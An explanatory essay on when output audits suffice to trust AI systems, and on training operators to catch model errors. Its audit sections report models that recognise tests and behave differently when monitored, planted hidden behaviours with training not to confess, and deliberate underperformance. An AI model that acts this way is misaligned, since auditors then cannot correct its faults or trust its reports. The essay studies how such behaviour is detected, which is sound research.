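The laboratory measured only the software, not the officers who check its results. Police inspectors reported on those checks in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence. Some did too little to confirm a match before acting on it, and in a small number of cases officers relied on one too heavily. Users had also searched with blurred pictures and pictures that showed several faces.

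## Deciding whether an output audit is enough

An audit can show that a system was right in nearly every test case without showing why. William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether good test results are enough to justify using such a system in military operations. The system may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons, and those reasons may later lead it to make disastrous mistakes.

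A detector that relies on snow would be an example. As long as the roads in use look like the roads in the test, relying on snow does no hidden harm, because the audit has already counted the mistakes it causes. It becomes dangerous when conditions change, for example when the launchers move somewhere without snow and the detector stops finding them. The answer to Boothby's question therefore depends largely on whether the team has good reason to expect the system to do as well in use as it did in the tests.

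### Trusting a process by its record

According to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow likely only if the machine is reliable and didn't produce today's cup by luck.

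Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations. Nobody can check every step of a large simulation, so if justified belief required such a check, nobody could justifiably believe the results. Under their "computational reliabilism", researchers may believe a result if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence for this:

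- verification, which checks that the program carries out the mathematical model correctly, and validation, which compares its results with measurements;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether quite different models give the same result;
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself.

Goldman's theory requires a process to be reliable, but doesn't require anyone to show that it is. Durán and Formanek do require researchers to show it, because a simulation that depends on random numbers is worthless if the program that generates them is faulty. Researchers must therefore have reasons to trust their checks as well as their results. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

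Durán and Formanek think much of their argument extends beyond simulations, but some of the evidence is weaker for neural networks. Verification compares a program with written equations, and nobody has written equations for what a launcher looks like. Engineers can verify that the software runs the network correctly, but not that the network computes the right thing. Robustness analysis works best when the models would go wrong in different ways. Durán and Formanek cite two epidemic simulations, one that represented individual Italians and another that divided the population into cells on a map. Ten detectors trained on the same snowy pictures, however, could agree only because they had all learned to respond to snow. Most of the evidence for a neural network therefore has to come from validation and past use, so the quality of the output audit matters even more.

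Even a justified belief may not be a good enough reason to act. Ganapini (2021) draws this distinction in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, which discusses a later paper by Durán and Karin Jongsma on medicine. If 95 of 100 flags are correct, an analyst may justifiably believe that a flagged vehicle is a launcher. That belief is a good reason to point another sensor at the vehicle, but a poor reason to attack it. Ganapini also finds Durán and Jongsma's signs of reliability "still quite unclear", so a team can't simply use them as a checklist.

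### What the institution has to explain

In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) regard computational reliabilism as essential but too focused on what engineers do in the laboratory. They argue that doctors also need an "institutional explanation", an account of why they should rely on a system in their own work. It covers what the designers wanted the system to do, how doctors took part in its design, how the institution measured its accuracy, and when it will audit the system again.

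For example, a doctor may know that a network for detecting melanoma was trained on photographs of skin, most of it light. Even without a heat map, the doctor can then see why the network should work and why it may be less reliable for patients with darker skin. Theunissen and Browning describe a cancer patient whose doctors pressed her to have another round of chemotherapy because a model predicted that the treatment would make a recurrence much less likely. The doctors couldn't say how the model's developers had trained it, which cancers it was most reliable for, or when anyone had last evaluated it. The prediction may have been correct, but they had no way to judge whether the model's record applied to her.

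This is only an anecdote, but the demand it illustrates is sensible. The main risk is that an institution gives a reassuring account that nobody can check. A radiologist learns very little from "We developed this with doctors." "An independent team tested version 14 on 3,000 scans from this hospital in March" is much more useful, because somebody can confirm it and notice when it goes out of date. Theunissen and Browning are less convincing when they say that an interpretable model would probably not have helped with the asthma error. Researchers found that error by reading a rule.

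### Six conditions

To decide whether an audit is enough, the risk owner needs to get from a failure rate on past cases to an estimate of future harm. A rough version of the calculation is

expected lasting failures ≤ N × p × (1 − r)

where N is the number of future uses, p is the highest failure rate consistent with the audit, and r is the share of failures that people catch and undo in time. Suppose a document sorter handles 100,000 documents, p is 1%, and staff correct 99% of its errors. At most about 10 documents stay lost. A weapon that picks its own targets 1,000 times, with a p of only 0.1% and no chance to undo an error, could be expected to make up to one wrongful attack.

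This calculation is sound only if six conditions hold. People must be able to find out which outputs were wrong. The test cases must resemble those in use, and there must be enough of them to support a low enough p. The system must stay unchanged after the audit and behave in tests as it does in use, or p will not apply to it. People must also be able to recover from the remaining failures, because no finite test brings p down to zero.

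Each condition can fail in a different way, and more testing is not always the remedy:

| Condition | How it might fail | What the failure calls for |
|---|---|---|
| People can tell which outputs were wrong | A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid | More data, for instance from lending to a small random sample of them; otherwise evidence from inside the model, or no use |
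| Test cases resemble use | The first snow falls | Narrower use until testers have footage of snow |
| There are enough cases | The decision requires a failure rate below one in a million, and testers have 3,000 cases | More data if that is practical; otherwise a use that can tolerate more failures |
| Failures are recoverable | A false flag leads directly to an attack | Narrower use, with an independent check before anyone acts; if no such check is possible, no use |
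| The system stays unchanged | The supplier updates the model every month | A fixed version, or new audit data after each update |
| The system behaves in tests as in use | A model recognises the test | Access to internals, and checks on real use |

Some conditions can partly make up for others. If errors are obvious and easy to undo, a team can begin with a small trial and collect representative cases from real use. If one error could kill someone, the team has to be confident about the other conditions before the first use.

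The last condition in the table is easy to overlook. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and applied full pollution controls only during them. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the software. An AI developer who knows which cases auditors will test can similarly adjust a model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

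An image detector receives only a picture, so it can treat a test differently only if the test pictures look different. A language model receives much more context, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 that recent models can recognise that they may be in a test and sometimes behave differently when monitored. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for output audits partly on the grounds that their results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. AISI's finding undermines that argument, because a model that recognises tests could pass every one of them and still behave differently in use.

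People also make mistakes, and we can't read an analyst's reasoning from their neurons. Boothby replies that others can identify, understand and learn from a person's mistakes, which may be impossible with AI. He may overestimate how well people know why they went wrong. But software, unlike an analyst or a combat dog, can repeat one mistake many times, so a fair comparison should count those repetitions as well as the average error rate.

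### What more access makes possible

When output tests can't settle whether a condition holds, auditors may ask for more access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels:

| Access | What auditors receive | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs for inputs they choose | Run test sets and look for failures by hand or by automated search |
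| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible answers | Search for failures more efficiently |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to retrain the model | Calculate which inputs will cause failures, look for features, and uncover hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Trace faults to their source and design better tests |

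Engineers who can see only the outputs would have to try many changes to a picture and might never find the one that most lowers the launcher score. With white-box access, they could calculate it, as an enemy with the weights would. They could also retrain a language model on a few harmful examples to see whether a dangerous ability that its developers had suppressed comes back, which matters if users or thieves could retrain it too.

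Casper and colleagues also describe how a model's internals could provide evidence that a failure is absent. For example, auditors might worry that a language model adapts its answers to its users' politics. By testing outputs, they can only collect examples in which it didn't. It would be stronger evidence if a classifier couldn't tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, provided the classifier was good enough to detect that information if it was there. If the classifier could tell, auditors would still need a paired test to learn whether the model uses the information.

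Outside-the-box access can be the easiest way to find a fault. Without interpretability tools, an engineer who looks through the detector's training pictures may see that most of the launchers stand on snow. Secrecy need not prevent such audits. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work on site, as nuclear inspectors do, or use a remote connection that lets them analyse the weights but not copy them.

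*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that output access is the minimum for an informative audit. Output access provides concrete evidence about the system itself, works for any kind of model and poses fewer security risks. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say. Their paper shows that auditors with more access can do more, but its list of available methods doesn't show how much more they find.

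### What auditors found when they looked inside

To measure this, researchers plant a behaviour or objective in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic gave four teams different access, and three of them found the planted objective. The result shows that auditors can sometimes uncover a hidden objective, but it doesn't show what access to the model's internals contributed, because one team may be more skilled than another, and a team that can search the training data may find the objective there without examining the model.

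Sheshadri and colleagues made the comparison repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and not to admit it. The agent could always chat with the model. The researchers gave the agent one extra tool at a time and let it investigate each model 16 times. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

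With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which needed only the target's outputs, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings of ordinary text, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. A similar tool that wrote the beginnings of the target's answers reached 51.6%.

Tools that used the model's internals did less well. They raised success from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. On models with stronger training against confession, they reduced success by between three and four percentage points on average. One tool meant to make models more honest lowered overall success to 22.3%, partly because models admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated those instead.

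Internal tools sometimes helped a great deal. The agent tested one of several models that were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. It found this behaviour once in 16 attempts with chat alone and eight times with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it towards questions about AI policy. With two of the output-only tools, it succeeded 15 times each.

These results don't show that an output audit is enough. The text-continuation tool did best on models trained on documents, probably because it led them to produce text like those documents, so part of its success may come from indirect access to the training data. On the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, average success was only 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Failing to find a hidden objective in such a model is therefore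 poor evidence that it has none. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an exercise in which access to outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for another confound, which is that an auditor may seem to learn from a model's internals what it could have learned by asking the model. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by applying a hidden rule that used one to four of ten facts. They also trained some models to explain the true rule and some to give a false explanation, while others received no training in explanation. An AI agent saw ten decisions by each model and had to predict others.

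When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as every internal tool. When they were false or missing, the best internal tools improved accuracy by only three to five percentage points. These tools measured how strongly each input affected the decision. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any internal tool can add:

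gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information the tool provides about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from the new case, the earlier decisions and the explanation. If the tool only repeats what the auditor knows, I is zero and the tool can't help.

The gain may differ in size for larger models or less artificial rules. The agent also had only ten decisions to learn from, whereas testers can run the vehicle detector on thousands of pictures. Testers therefore have less need for internal tools to discover a simple rule, but the extra pictures don't reduce the need for those tools to discover a failure that none of the pictures triggers.

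The way researchers train test models can also distort the comparison. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that training had damaged the models' ability to hold an ordinary conversation. When they trained new versions with a different method, one internal tool tended to become more useful on the models whose general abilities had improved most. Some of the tool's poor results in *Pando* may therefore reflect damage to the models, though this correlation doesn't prove it.

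Wang and colleagues planted biases in medical models. Some models favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, some favoured more aggressive treatment for young patients, and some favoured lower doses for Asian patients. All three internal tools helped an AI auditor find the racial bias, but one made the auditor worse at finding the age bias. Chatting with a model worked best when its written reasoning mentioned the bias. The auditor also started with ten biased answers, a clue that a hospital would not normally have.

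These experiments suggest that a team should use good output tools first and not expect the weights alone to solve its problem. The hidden behaviours all came from deliberate, narrow training, which may make them easier to find than faults that arise by accident. Better auditing agents may also get more out of the same tools, so the results don't set an upper limit on how useful access could be. If a team needs more than outputs, it should ask for the training data as well as the weights, and the auditors should report which of the two led to each finding.

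### A document sorter

Suppose a government office receives 2,000 documents a day, and a language model sends each to one of ten teams. Staff can recognise a misdirected document and forward it to the right team within hours. Testers sort a random sample of 3,000 recent documents by hand and find that the model got 60 wrong, or 2%. The office can therefore expect about 40 errors a day, which it may well accept to save the work of sorting by hand.

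An output audit is enough here. After each update, the office can test the model on a fresh sample of documents. The model might behave differently in a test than in normal use, but staff would notice a rise in errors because teams would forward more misdirected documents to each other. A team might ignore a document instead of forwarding it, so staff should also check a small random sample of everything the model has sorted.

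Some errors can't be fixed afterwards, though. A flood warning that spends a day with the wrong team may be useless by the time somebody forwards it. The office should have people sort messages from emergency services and use the model for the rest. If the office later wants the model to decide which documents to destroy, the same audit will no longer be enough, even if the error rate hasn't changed.

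### A diagnostic aid

Suppose a hospital wants to use a neural network that marks suspicious areas on lung scans. Whether an output audit is enough depends mainly on what happens to the scans the network leaves unmarked. If a radiologist reads every scan first and the network then suggests areas for a second look, the radiologist may still catch a tumour that the network misses. If nobody reads the unmarked scans, a missed tumour may grow until doctors can no longer treat it.

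The hospital can rely on an audit of its own scans if it uses the network only for a second look, provided the audit has enough patients from each group and enough follow-up to reveal missed tumours. It also has to make sure that radiologists don't become less careful because the network will look again. Before it leaves any scans unread by radiologists, the hospital needs much longer follow-up and an investigation of shortcuts like the one found in the COVID-19 models. If it can't get these, a radiologist should continue to read every scan.

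An output audit can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because its patients may change. Theunissen and Browning describe how American hospitals began using an Epic model early in the pandemic to predict which COVID-19 patients would get worse, although nobody had tested it independently. They think this was arguably no riskier than the alternatives, because doctors knew so little about the disease. Eight months later, the virus and the patients had changed, doctors knew far more, and it was no longer acceptable to keep relying on the model without an independent test. A hospital should therefore decide in advance which changes in its patients, diseases or equipment will require a new audit.

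Accuracy also doesn't settle what a particular patient should do. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) compares the view that validation is enough with the view that doctors also need an explanation of each output. Holm accepts that validation may be enough in some cases, but not when a doctor and patient have to decide together. In one example, an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. The doctor can describe the system's accuracy and the side effects of surgery, but can't say why the system ranks this treatment above the others.

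The patient is owed reasons for the recommendation, as are other people affected by a model's output. But part of what she needs is evidence about how patients like her fare under each treatment, which clinical trials can provide without anyone examining the model's internals. Her own priorities matter too, and as Holm points out, a system's output can't determine those, however accurate it is. The hospital could use the network to find possible tumours on the basis of an output audit and still refuse to let a similar system choose treatments.

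### A targeting aid

The vehicle detector fails more of the conditions. After an attack, nobody may be able to reach the wreckage to find out what the vehicle was. Developers may retrain the detector every few weeks. The enemy can also influence which cases the detector sees, so the usual statistics can mislead. Even if the detector finds every launcher in 3,000 test pictures, an enemy that discovers a paint pattern that hides one launcher can paint all its launchers the same way.

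Boothby says that tests should reproduce the kinds, sources and quantity of data that a system will receive, and the tasks it will perform. This is good advice, and it also applies to linked systems. If a detector, a program that combines reports, and a program that ranks targets are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will be right together only about 86% of the time, so testers have to audit the whole chain. Boothby also wants testers to have a complete list of everything that could make a system fail, including hacking and deception, but nobody can produce such a list for an opaque model facing an inventive enemy.

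He expects states to treat trust as a matter of degree and set thresholds for different uses, and he imagines a scale from zero to ten. Thresholds would be useful, but a single number could hide the most important problem. A very accurate detector might score nine even though nobody can undo the attacks its mistakes lead to. A reviewer would learn more from a separate judgement on each condition.

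An output audit can be enough if analysts use the detector only to choose which vehicles to examine first, stay within conditions that testers have covered, and don't report unflagged roads as clear. If the detector's label is part of the case for an attack, the armed force needs independent evidence about the vehicle, ideally from a sensor that the same paint or decoy wouldn't fool. It also has to audit the whole procedure, including what analysts do when the two sources disagree.

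If the detector were to select and attack vehicles by itself, the armed force would need to be confident that the detector wouldn't fail in ways no practical output audit could rule out. Engineers should have access to the weights and training data, which would let them discover a reliance on snow and search for dangerous paint patterns. But they couldn't be sure of finding every pattern, and an attack could not be undone. The force should not use the detector this way unless it can add an independent check before each attack.

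## Training operators and testing their understanding

The estimate of lasting failures in the document sorter and the weapon depended on r, the share of failures that people catch and undo in time. An organisation that assumes a value for r without measuring it may badly overestimate how safe its system is. It can measure r by giving operators cases with known answers, including some the system got wrong, and recording what they do.

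### Test the predictions, then the decisions

In the first part of such a test, the analyst looks at 100 pictures without the detector's output and marks the ones they expect the detector to get wrong. This tests functional understanding directly. In the second part, the analyst sees 100 similar pictures with the detector's output and decides whether to accept each output. This tests appropriate reliance, which means following a system's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

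Suppose the detector is right in 80 of those 100 cases, and the analyst responds like this:

| | Analyst accepts | Analyst overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Detector wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |

If every override reverses the answer, the pair gets 76 + 6 = 82 cases right, two more than the detector alone. The analyst caught only 6 of the detector's 20 errors, so r is 0.3. An analyst who overrode ten outputs at random would typically reject eight right ones and two wrong ones, leaving the pair with 74 cases right. This analyst therefore knows a little about when the detector fails.

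The general formula is

pair's accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × q

where a is the system's accuracy, p is the share of right outputs the operator accepts, and q is the share of wrong outputs the operator overrides. Here p is 0.95 and q is 0.3. Now suppose the analyst gets a better detector, with an accuracy of 95%, and keeps the same p and q. The pair's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.3, or about 92%, which is three points worse than the detector alone. The new detector gives 19 right outputs for every wrong one, so even rare mistaken overrides do more damage than the good ones repair. An organisation that upgrades its system may have to retrain its operators for this reason alone.

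Accuracy counts all errors equally, but one kind of error often does more harm than another. If overriding a flag just means asking another sensor to look, the four needless overrides use some sensor time, while each wrong flag the analyst accepts could endanger a lorry driver. The organisation should therefore report p and q separately and consider how much harm each kind of error does.

Comparing the two parts of the test shows trainers what to work on. An analyst who can't predict the detector's errors needs to learn how it fails. One who predicts 15 errors in 20 but overrides only 6 may lack time, confidence or the authority to disagree, and more lessons about the detector won't help with those.

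It also helps to record the analyst's answer before showing the detector's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, and in 20 of them people decided before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. Suppose the analyst's first answers were right on 60 of the 80 pictures the detector got right and on 10 of the 20 it got wrong. Seeing the detector's answers then led the analyst to correct 16 of 20 mistakes and to abandon 4 of 10 right answers. On the other 10 detector errors that the analyst accepted, both had made the same mistake independently. Teaching the analyst to stand firm would at best prevent four of the 14 missed errors. Preventing the other ten would take more practice at recognising vehicles, or another sensor.

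For numerical outputs, researchers often measure the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the model's. Someone who values an apartment at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5. The weight measures only how much the model influenced the person, and a high weight is good only if the model is right.

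Asking operators how much they trust a system cannot replace any of these measures. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, whether or not it is right.

One operator's score is also imprecise. With only 20 wrong outputs in the test, the analyst's true q could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Testers can narrow that range by including more wrong outputs than the detector normally produces, because they calculate p and q separately. But operators may check more carefully once they notice how often the system is wrong.

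### Automation bias and knowledge of AI

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an analyst repeats the system's wrong label for a lorry. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when an analyst reports a foggy road as clear. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice even when there is good evidence for relying on it.

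Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how knowledge of AI affects these tendencies among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion would be right.

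The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with some background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If they are right, a short general course on AI could make some operators more likely to rely on it too much.

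The curve shows how often people switched, though, and someone who switches less may be rejecting good advice as well as bad. The study also found that, among people who had done badly in practice rounds, about half of the switches that affected accuracy improved it for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% for those with a lot. Both results are correlations, and the top of the scale rests on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

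Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Those percentages include trials where the AI's advice was right, so this mistake was impossible. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

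Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. This comparison is less reliable because the 516 trials counted for the cadets seem to include those where a cadet's first answer already matched the advice, so there was no reason to switch. That total is about the number of easier rounds with AI advice that 236 people would have had.

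Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that the cadets' training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did, by which time AI was more familiar. The cadets did have a habit worth teaching. They switched nearly twice as often when told that an adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still going on. The public hardly distinguished between the two.

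### What explanations changed

Operators who accept too many wrong outputs might accept fewer if they could see how the model reached each one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the first experiment, the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and people saw either its prediction alone or its formula as well. The researchers compared the groups on apartments for which every version of the model made the same prediction.

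People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better by accepting the model's price.

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the predicted price was much too high, and anyone reading the formula could have seen why. Yet people who saw the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't see it. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted those who saw the formula from the odd combination of rooms. An operator therefore has to be able to notice when a model's output is wrong as well as predict what it will be, so the first part of the analyst's test covers errors.

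These participants were members of the public, and an expert might use an explanation better. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

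Patient Safety Learning's summary (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4% compared with working without AI. Predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered accuracy by 11.3%. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This should have exposed the problem, but it did not prevent the loss of accuracy. An explanation can show that a model is relying on the wrong part of an image, but the reader has to recognise the error and act on it, usually within a few seconds.

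Explanations may add little even when the model is good. In an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The second gain could be due to chance.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations of participants' scores, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. Neither showing people an explanation nor showing them the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

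It mattered much more who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. One experiment used the same design for three tasks, two of which show the contrast clearly:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
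| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, so an analyst may learn to use the detector better by practising without it. As systems improve, more of them will outperform, on average, the people who check them. That doesn't automatically justify removing the people, because those averages come from tasks like the ones the AI was built for, and an operator may be most valuable in situations nobody tested.

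*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the two parts of appropriate reliance. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable. An AI that was right 75% of the time gave them its opinion, with or without an explanation. Some people also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications.

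| What people saw | Accepted right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall advice with an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Advice in parts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Advice in parts with explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised the share of right advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%, averaged over both kinds of advice. The share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could easily be chance. People made slightly better decisions because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right, with no sign that they became better at telling right advice from wrong. Across the whole experiment, they rejected right advice more than twice as many times as wrong advice. Someone who accepted all the advice would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any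 of the four groups.

### Where explanations helped

Some experiments have found larger benefits, but the kind of advice they tested matters. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an improvement among clinicians, but every piece of advice in the study was correct, so anything that made clinicians agree with it more often would have improved their decisions. The same explanations might also have made wrong advice more persuasive, which the study couldn't have detected.

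The type of explanation matters too. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to decide on eight loan applications each. Listing the importance of each fact did not improve their accuracy. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the AI's answer, did, although people found them harder to understand. Counterfactuals may have helped because they give the reader something to check. For example, if the AI would have approved the loan with €50 less debt, the decision was close. But people given counterfactuals also relied on the AI more when it was right, so some of the gain may again have come from agreeing more often.

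A third approach is to explain why the advice might be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had people answer a series of questions with an AI's help and rate their trust in it after each one. The AI gave reasons for its next answer when a person's trust was low, and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and raised accuracy by up to 20%. The results suggest that explanations can help people reject wrong advice when the explanations counteract the mistake a person is most likely to make. The approach requires a good measure of trust, and the researchers had to keep asking people for ratings because they could not reliably infer trust from behaviour.

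### Training that teaches failures

Most of the relevant experiments vary what people see or the order in which they see it, and few include more than an hour of training. They still give some guidance on how to teach operators the failure modes they need to recognise.

#### Practice with feedback

In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, people answered 30 questions and learned the right answer after each. Some participants were doctors diagnosing invented patients. After initially disagreeing with the AI, they switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When they disagreed and the AI was right, they kept their own diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Even with feedback after every question, their decisions depended heavily on how much they trusted the AI in general.

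This result is discouraging, but participants had little to learn beyond how the AI's displayed confidence related to its accuracy. A program simulated the AI and decided at random whether each answer would be right, with better odds when it displayed more confidence. No symptom or type of patient made an error more likely. If a detector mislabels lorries carrying pipes at dawn, its operator can discover that pattern, so feedback could be more useful in real training than it was here.

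The practice cases also have to include examples of the model failing. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues let people practise on ten apartments and told them the actual prices, but this practice did not prepare them for an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom. If a detector fails in 2% of cases, 50 randomly chosen practice pictures contain one failure on average, but there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that they contain none.

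#### Showing failure cases

Trainers should therefore choose failures deliberately, but showing only failures is risky. People tend to trust a model less after watching it make a mistake, which is why Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed the strange apartments last. An analyst who has just seen 40 mislabelled lorries might start rejecting correct flags too.

Trainers can reduce this risk by presenting cases in sets. One set might contain a pipe lorry that the detector mislabels at dawn, the same lorry correctly ignored at midday, and a real launcher correctly flagged at dawn. An analyst who distrusts every output will get two of the three wrong. To get all three right, they have to consider the light and the load together.

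Warning people about a particular failure can help them correct it. In their fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some of the 800 participants a message saying that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model's inflated prices more than participants who saw no message, and seeing the model's formula no longer made them significantly worse at correcting the prices. The warning resembles a line on the analyst's page of instructions, except that it appeared at the moment of decision. Such a warning works only for failures that somebody has already identified. The researchers suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases, which might catch some failures that nobody has identified.

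#### Deciding before seeing the output

In the third experiment, 999 people estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, people who saw the formula were no worse at correcting the strange prices than people who saw a black box. Making their own estimate may have led them to notice the odd rooms, or seeing that estimate may have kept them from moving towards the model's prediction.

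Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods with positive results. It makes people think before they accept advice, for example by having them answer before they see it. But participants in the aircraft experiments also answered first and still followed some wrong advice. Answering first also takes time, and it can defeat the purpose of a system that searches more footage than people can watch. An analyst could answer first during training and on a sample of real cases, and use the detector normally for the rest.

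Forced pauses are a less demanding alternative. Srinivasan and Thomason found that pauses reduced over-reliance when people's trust was high, but did not help when low trust led people to reject correct advice.

#### Breaking advice into parts

Mishra and colleagues tested whether people would check advice more carefully if they could see that the evidence conflicted, by showing them the separate verdicts on photographs and specifications. Seeing both verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%. People took agreement between the verdicts as confirmation, but their decisions hardly changed when the verdicts disagreed.

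Overall, accuracy rose by about two points, which is too small a gain to rule out chance. The gain also depended on the AI being right 75% of the time. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered accuracy slightly.

The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its parts agreed. People who ignored disagreement were therefore right to do so, though they couldn't have known it. In a real system, disagreement may well mean an error, so a team that wants to show the parts should first measure how often the system is wrong when they disagree and teach operators that figure. Mishra and colleagues also suggest showing the parts only when they conflict, so that agreement can't make the advice more persuasive than it should be.

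The best-supported course for the analyst would combine several of these methods. The analyst would first practise recognising vehicles without the detector, then study sets of its failures and successes. For each example, they would give their own answer before seeing the detector's output, then learn the correct answer. The final test should use new pictures, including some taken in conditions outside the detector's operating limits, where the right response is to stop using it. The analyst should retake the test whenever the detector is retrained.

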